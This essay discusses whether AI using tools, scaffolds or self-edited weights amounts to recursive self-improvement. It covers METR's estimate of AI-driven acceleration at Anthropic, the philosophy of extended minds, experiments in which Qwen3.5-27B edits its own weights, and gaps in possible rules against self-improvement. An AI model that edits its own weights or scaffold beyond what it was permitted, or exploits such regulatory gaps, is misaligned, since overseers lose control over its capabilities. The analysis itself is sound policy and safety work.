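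So a fixed core did help to train its successors, but the effect was small compared with other progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. At that rate, researchers gain 1% in about two days. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%. The feedback is also slow, because a faster training program improves the core only when the developer trains a new model, which takes far longer than writing another tool.

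AlphaEvolve used models much weaker than today's, so its savings are not a limit on what current systems could achieve. But even a large gain in engineering speed produces a smaller gain in overall AI progress, because engineering is only some of the relevant labour and better algorithms also require computing power for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data. These figures imply that AI is making algorithmic progress roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

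### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a much larger effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

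Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further caveats from METR. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double in speed until late 2025. Anthropic may just have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case AI assistance need not have contributed much. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. But according to Rodriguez, it thinks that a hiring spree,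 new data or a research breakthrough could not explain why the speed-up has lasted so long.

OpenAI tracks how well its models predict unseen text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes a steep improvement in this measure in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. This doesn't contradict METR, since the two accounts cover different companies and METR's index also counts gains from later stages of training, but it does show that progress can speed up sharply for reasons other than automation.

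If METR is right, the result supports the route from tool-making to new cores much more than the strong claim. Anthropic's researchers use Claude as a tool that mostly assists them, and people remain in charge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), understands METR to have found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

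The AI also changed during the period. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. Staff said the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive, twice their figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these self-reports as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, by Amdahl's law a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company would mean that AI was speeding up only about half of the work.

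Anthropic could separate the effect of better tools from the effect of better models by having some teams keep an old model but use every new tool and scaffold, while other teams use new models with the old tools. METR's public findings include no such comparison.

### Better training methods and longer tasks

Other recent evidence points to better cores. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 calculations.

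Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much can change after pretraining. Its capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and it beat GPT-4.5, which predicts text better. Kaplan attributes this to reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, solve scientific problems and work as agents. Part of a newer model's apparent gain from tools therefore comes from its core being better at using them. An AI with a fixed core could get new tools but not the training to use them well.

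Kaplan's finding also makes the fixed-core assumption less likely to keep holding. Better algorithms come largely from ideas, code and experiments, so an AI that writes software could help hasten its successor, whereas it could do little if progress depended mainly on more chips. McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that progress may speed up as AI takes on more of this research, even if training runs don't grow much.

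Chips still matter, partly because some algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) gives the invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Some measured algorithmic progress would then disappear if computing power stopped growing. Davidson expects this to be only a small obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, given how companies probably measure their progress.

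METR measures the *time horizon* of a model together with its tools. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* forecast had therefore not arrived by November 2026.

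By these figures, a scaffold that doubled a fixed core's time horizon would keep it level with the newest models for only 3.6 months. To keep up for a year, the AI would need tools that extended its horizon tenfold, and then tenfold again the following year.

METR's time horizon trend seems sound. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Real work may also be harder than the test tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

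Models also do worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI models, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Earlier tests left this kind of work to the core, and AI research involves a lot of it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but none on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools. This seems to favour tools as the cause of recent progress, but Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of test. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

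### Limits outside the AI

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. An AI might write better scheduling software for a hospital in an afternoon, for example, but the hospital would still have to test it, connect it to patient records and change how its staff work. An AI with a better core would face the same delays, so even if capability jumped in a day, the effects could be gradual.

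Barriers to adopting new tools are probably weakest inside AI companies. A developer that wants a faster training program controls the code and the computers, and needs nobody else's permission to use it. Work on a better core model may therefore speed up before hospitals or courts change much.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that this would be enough for superintelligence in every field. Models become good at what they can practise, and for most work companies have descriptions of the job but no record of how people do it. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. AI researchers in a data centre could raise scores on their own tests without knowing whether the new model was better at negotiating a contract or running a company. Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve this because some necessary information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist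 until someone tries to sell to them.

Tools could also affect the speed of takeoff by producing training data. An AI that works with a company's accounts or with laboratory instruments produces a record of what succeeded and what failed. A fixed-core AI can keep that record as notes, but a developer can use it to train the next core.

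## What counts as self-improvement

When an AI writes a program that makes it better at its work, we could say that it has improved itself or only that it has better equipment. The choice doesn't change what the AI can do, but it matters when a law or a company's safety policy restricts self-improvement, because somebody then has to decide which changes the restriction covers.

### Where definitions draw the line

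Yudkowsky coined the term *seed AI* for an AI that starts recursive self-improvement by rewriting its own source code. On this view, the part that makes the discoveries must itself change. Yudkowsky accepts that one human discovery helps people make others, but points out that nobody has rewritten the human brain. By the same standard, a fixed-core AI is not a seed AI, however many tools it makes.

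The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes three levels of change:

- *Self-modification* changes a program's code without making the program better. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves so that security software won't recognise them.
- *Self-improvement* makes a program better at its job, for example by tuning its settings to the people who use it. The basic method usually stays the same, and the gains soon diminish.
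- *Recursive self-improvement* also makes a program better at improving itself. Only this kind could replace the original method with a completely different one, and do so several times.

According to Yampolskiy, a system that buys more computer memory of the kind it already has is not recursively self-improving, because it performs better but is no better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to design a faster kind of memory. This distinction is not clear-cut, because buying more memory would also speed up the system's improvements if a shortage was holding up its experiments.

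It can also be hard to tell whether a general-purpose AI has improved because, as Yampolskiy notes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another. For instance, Mohsenvand's early arithmetic adapter made a model much better at sums but worse at following instructions.

The word "self" is also a problem, because an AI that replaces most of its code in each round keeps little of the original after a few rounds. To avoid this problem, Yampolskiy suggests the term recursive *source-code* improvement, in which a system tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

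In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes an intelligence explosion in which no system has to change itself. Each AI creates a significantly more intelligent one, which creates the next. The crucial assumption is the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers notes that this could fail if, for example, a 10% increase in intelligence allowed only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each increase would be half the previous one (a cascade factor of 0.5), and the total gain would level off at a little over 20%.

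Chalmers also restates the argument without relying on the idea of intelligence. This version requires a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. Programming ability is one candidate. The capacity must also correlate with something people care about, such as the ability to do science. A fixed core and its tools could in principle fit this description if each set of tools made the whole system proportionately better at creating the next set.

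The survey by Ren and colleagues uses the broadest definition of self-improvement. It defines an agent as a model plus its scaffold, which includes prompts, memory and tools. Self-improvement is any lasting improvement to the model or the scaffold that results from the agent's own activity. A tool saved for later tasks counts, but material that disappears from the context window when the task ends does not. The survey also separates skills that act on the task, such as a routine for collecting wood in a game, from skills that act on the agent, such as a routine for writing new tools. Improving a skill of the second kind makes the agent better at changing itself.

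Whether an AI has improved itself can depend on the definition, even when everyone agrees on what the AI did. Suppose an AI writes a program that finds errors in its other programs. This is not self-improvement by Yudkowsky's standard, because the AI's core is the same, but it is by the survey's definition once the AI saves the program for later use. It might also meet Yampolskiy's definition of recursive self-improvement, since the AI can now produce better programs, including better error-finders.

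### Three tests

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Is the changed part inside the system?
2. Did the system make the change?
3. Does the change help the system make further changes?

The table answers the question about location twice, once for the core alone and once for the core with its scaffold and tools.

| Case | Does the core change? | Does the whole system change? | Did the AI make the change? | Does it help with further changes? |
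|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading a calculator | No | Yes | It chose the tool, but people wrote it | Hardly |
| Keeping notes | No | Yes, if the notes outlast the task | Yes | If they record lessons about making tools |
| Building a tool library | No | Yes | Yes | If some of the tools help to make tools |
| Rewriting the scaffold | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some programming tests |
| Renting more computers | No | Yes | Yes | It speeds them up |
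| Calling a stronger AI | No | Only if the access lasts | It made the call, but others built the stronger AI | Possibly a great deal |
| Editing its own weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet shown |
| Training a successor | No, it creates another core | If the successor takes over its work | Yes | If the successor is better at building AI |

Renting computers is a hard case because it can help an AI work faster without making it more intelligent, at least if speed is separate from intelligence, as Chalmers treats it. With twice as many computers, an AI might run twice as many experiments a day without designing any of them better. But in the growth equations for tool-making, more computing power raises c, the speed at which the core makes tools. A forecaster should therefore count the rented computers even if a philosopher would not call them self-improvement.

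If an AI calls a stronger one to write better tools for it, the weaker AI improves, but mostly through the stronger AI's work. If the weaker AI then learns from those tools how to write its own, the later improvements are more clearly self-improvement.

If an AI creates a successor and the developer retires the old model, giving its notes, tools and job to the new one, it is natural to say that the system has a better core. If both models keep running, there are two AIs. The old core is unchanged in either case, and creating a successor does not guarantee progress. Hall points out that if humans can create an AI equal to themselves, that AI could presumably create another equal, but it doesn't follow that either could improve without limit.

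People and AI also often share responsibility for a change. In the scaffold experiments described earlier, the AI wrote the new code, but people supplied the tests and decided how to choose among the versions. Yampolskiy calls a process *direct* if the system is responsible for all the changes to itself and *indirect* if, for example, human scientists and an AI work together. By this standard, nearly all current AI development is indirect, even where AI writes most of the code.

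One part of a system can also improve another part without getting better at making improvements. Yampolskiy reports that Yudkowsky calls this *non-recursive optimization*. For example, a fixed core might write better and better accounting programs. The term is less accurate for an AI that rewrites its scaffold, because the scaffold helps produce the next rewrite, as the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment suggests.

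### Whether a tool can be part of a mind

Whether a tool is part of a system depends on where the system ends. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a human mind can extend beyond the skull. It begins with the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine rotating a shape, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit.

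Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. We would readily call the implant's work part of the player's thinking, and they argue that the button's work differs only in its location. Their *parity principle* generalises this to say that if part of the world does something we would call thinking in the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

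The principle applies easily to arithmetic, and Clark and Chalmers mention long multiplication with pen and paper. When a model multiplies two numbers with its own weights, we say the model did the calculation. By parity, a calculator that does the same job would also be part of the AI's thinking. The calculator still counts even though the core has to decide when to use it, because the player with the implant also has to choose between the implant and ordinary imagination.

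Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from thinking to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, remembers the address and walks there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. An otherwise identical Otto whose notebook wrongly listed 51st Street would walk there instead. Similarly, two copies of a model with the same weights but different notes may act differently, so tests of the weights alone can miss something important about each copy.

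Critics object that constant use does not make a thing part of the thinker. A plant depends on sunlight all day, but the sun is not part of the plant. This is a good objection to arguments from dependence alone, but the parity principle also requires the notebook to do the job that memory would otherwise do. It is harder to say whether the notebook does the same job. Inga may remember the museum when she hears a painter's name, while Otto has to open his notebook to be reminded of it. An AI's stored notes likewise help only if the core looks them up.

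Another objection is that calculators and notebooks are too easy to take away to count as part of the mind. On this view, the true mind is the constant core that a person carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers accept that this core is worth studying separately, but reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and that even the brain temporarily loses abilities in sleep or drunkenness. They also note that people's brains develop around the tools they grow up with. Similarly, when developers train a model to use tools, its weights come to depend on having tools available.

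Not every useful object qualifies, though. *The Extended Mind*, an online summary of the paper, lists four conditions for counting outside information among a person's beliefs:

- It is constantly available.
- The person can get at it directly when they need it.
- They accept it automatically when they retrieve it.
- They consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

A permanent store of an AI's own notes could meet the conditions about availability, but a website it visits once could not. Conscious acceptance is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether language models are conscious.

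Automatic acceptance is a poor test of whether a tool is part of an AI, because a tool would qualify only when the AI stopped checking it. The models that repeated false search results came closer to passing this test than a model that checked everything would have, even though the careful model would use its tools better.

The parity principle also works in the opposite direction. Someone who feels sure that the Tetris button is not part of the player's mind could conclude that the implant isn't either. The principle requires only that we treat the two cases alike, so I don't think it can settle what counts as self-improvement, though it does show that location alone is a weak reason to exclude a tool.

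Even if tools are part of the mind, the core may still limit it. In the 2010 paper, Chalmers counts a human brain as an artificial system if technology extends it far beyond its natural abilities. But he expects a brain-based system to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because the biological core would limit its speed and perhaps its thinking. A fixed-core AI could run into the same kind of limit.

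### A model that edits its own weights

So far we have assumed that the core stays fixed. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that this may not hold for long, even without a new training run. In the earlier paper, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters and publicly available weights, inspect and edit a copy of itself.

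In each session, the model first saw its results on a set of practice mathematics problems. It could then write programs to read and change its weights, look at its internal activity, and run the edited version on more practice problems. The software blocked the usual training methods, which calculate how to adjust every weight, so the model had to work out what to change and by how much.

To test an edit, the model compared its answers with and without the change, using the same problems and random seeds. In the main experiment, the software then tested the chosen edit once on 256 reserved problems. After seeing the result, the model decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

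Fan and colleagues report all of the first eight sessions under these rules. In three, the model rejected every edit, and in two more it withdrew its edit after the final check. In the other three, it submitted an edit. Fan and colleagues tested these three edits on 490 problems the model had never seen, with eight answers to each. One edit brought a gain of 0.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the other two clearly helped.

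| Version of the model | Correct answers | Answers that ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 57.2% | 33.6% |
| With the edit from session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% |
| With the edit from session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% |

The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers and raised accuracy by 6.6 points. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers lose earlier information faster, so long reasoning was less likely to get stuck.

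Most of the gain probably came from finishing more answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, slightly more than accuracy rose. On one problem, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. The edit may therefore have reduced repetition without making the model better at mathematics. A scaffold that detected the repetition and restarted the answer might have achieved some of the same gain without changing the core.

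In a separate test, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting part of one layer with random numbers, after which it solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the damaged part and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 other parts of the network because it wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread. Together, these changes raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. With only the change to the damaged part, the copy reached 55.0%. The undamaged model did all the reasoning, so this was closer to repairing another model than to self-repair.

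Smaller models from the same family failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. Every edit the 4-billion model tested left it unable to solve any problems, and it eventually withdrew them all. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The 4- and 9-billion models mostly added random noise to their weights, while the largest model measured how its internal activity differed between finished and unfinished answers. Similarly, weaker cores sometimes did worse with tools they had made themselves.

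Even the large model had mixed results under the earlier rules, which had no final check on reserved problems. It withdrew its edit in one session and submitted an edit that gained only 1.1 points in another. The larger gains came after the researchers improved the testing procedure, so they deserve some of the credit.

The results do not show improvements building on one another. Accuracy rose over the eight sessions, but every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the last, so the model that had gained 6.6 points never edited itself.

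### An agent that edits itself between tasks

The second paper, *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing that. In it, the same 27-billion-parameter model carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The model had 50 steps per task and up to 512 tokens per step. On nearly half of its steps, it reached the token limit while still reasoning and so did nothing.

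Between stretches of work, the agent studied its record, edited its weights and tested the result, in a period the researchers call a night. Each night started from the previous night's final weights. The agent kept an edit only if it held up on practice tasks reserved for testing.

The agent kept one edit in four nights, a change on the second night to one of the 1,184 blocks of numbers that make up its network. This raised the share of unfamiliar tasks it completed from 41.6% to 45.2%. The share of steps without an action fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, and the agent used about 8% fewer tokens per task. Its success rate in rooms that had not appeared in its practice tasks rose from 37.8% to 42.2%, so the improvement extended beyond familiar places.

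On the third night, the edited agent looked for a further improvement and found none. On the fourth, it found an edit that seemed to help in its own tests, but it withdrew the edit when the reserved tasks did not confirm the gain. Fan and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement "by construction", because each night's agent is the product of the nights before. The procedure does have that form, but it produced a measured improvement only once, before these two attempts.

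That is not surprising, because an edit that shortens an agent's replies in a simulated kitchen has no obvious bearing on its skill at analysing neural networks. As with rewriting scaffolds, gains can build on one another only if the agent gets better at a task related to making improvements. Two nights are also too few to rule out further gains.

The gain also depends on the experimenters' choice of a 512-token limit, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. Raising it would probably have reduced wasted steps, though each step would have used more compute. Editing the weights has the advantage of adding no compute to later steps. The successful night took 7.7 hours on a single GPU, and the agent benefits on every later task.

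These results weaken some reasons for assuming a fixed core more than others. A 27-billion-parameter model is far from the strongest available, so lack of skill may not hold back more capable AIs for long. The gains also show that at least this core could be improved. But a model still can't edit weights that are locked on a company's servers, and a rule against editing could still apply. Whether a capable AI's core stays fixed may increasingly depend on what people permit.

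So far, editing weights by reasoning has produced modest gains. Rewriting the scaffold raised a somewhat larger Qwen model's score by more than 40 points on one set of programming exercises. The tests are too different to compare directly, but nothing here suggests that editing weights by reasoning now works better than improving tools and scaffolds.

### What a rule against self-improvement would cover

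The effect of a ban on "self-improving AI" would depend on how it defined the AI, the improvement and the AI's role in making the improvement. The table applies five possible rules to four of the cases above.

| Possible rule | Building a tool library | Rewriting the scaffold | Editing its own weights | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI may not change its own weights | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, because the new weights belong to another model |
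| Every training run needs approval | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if editing is not training | Needs approval |
| An AI may not create a more capable AI | Depends on whether "AI" includes tools | Depends on whether "AI" includes the scaffold | Forbidden, if the edited model counts as a new AI | Forbidden, if the successor is more capable |
| An AI may not make itself better at AI research | Forbidden, if the tools help with AI research | Forbidden, if it helps with AI research | Forbidden, if it helps with AI research | Depends on whether a successor counts as "itself" |
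| Developers must pause if AI doubles the speed of AI research | Counts towards the limit | Counts towards the limit | Counts towards the limit | Counts towards the limit |

A rule against changing an AI's weights is easy to state, and a developer can check compliance by seeing whether the numbers in a file have changed. But the rule would not cover anything a fixed-core AI does, however capable the whole system became. It would also allow an AI to train a better successor, which may be what most worries the people writing the rule.

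A rule requiring approval for training runs would probably cover successor models. But regulators would have to decide whether the edits in the November papers count as training, because the edits change a model's weights without the usual training calculations. They also take a few hours on one GPU, so a rule that applied only above a large amount of computing power would not cover them.

A rule against creating a "more capable AI" again raises the question of where the system ends. If "AI" means the model alone, an agent could rewrite its whole scaffold without breaking the rule. If it means the model and everything it uses, saving a useful script might technically create a more capable AI. A legislature could avoid this by setting a minimum gain, but it would have to specify the tasks, because the benefit of tools varies between them. Tools doubled one model's score on charts but added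 almost nothing to its score on long documents.

Restricting improvements that help with further improvements comes closest to addressing what makes recursive self-improvement worrying. This restriction is also the hardest to apply, because ordinary software can help with further improvements. A program that finds coding errors helps an AI write both a payroll system and the code for training the next model. Exempting general-purpose software might therefore leave some of the most important tools unrestricted.

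The wording about human involvement also matters. If a law banned only AIs that improve themselves without human intervention, a company could comply by having an employee approve each change, even if the employee understood few of them. The law would also not cover people who use AI to speed up their own research, which is how METR describes the work at Anthropic. METR's findings suggest that this indirect improvement can be large.

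A limit on the speed of research avoids many of these problems, since it applies whether the gain comes from weights, tools or better teamwork. But somebody has to measure the speed and work out how much of it is due to AI. The dispute over METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how difficult that is. A company could exceed the limit because it hired more people, or stay below it because a shortage of chips hid the effect of better tools.

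A developer's safety policy might instead set a threshold for ability, such as being able to do an experienced researcher's work. Tools and scaffolds should count towards such a threshold, because the whole system affects people, not just the model. A company that tested a model only when its weights changed would miss gains from later scaffolds, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine produced. It would need to test the model with the best tools available, and test it again when those tools improved substantially.
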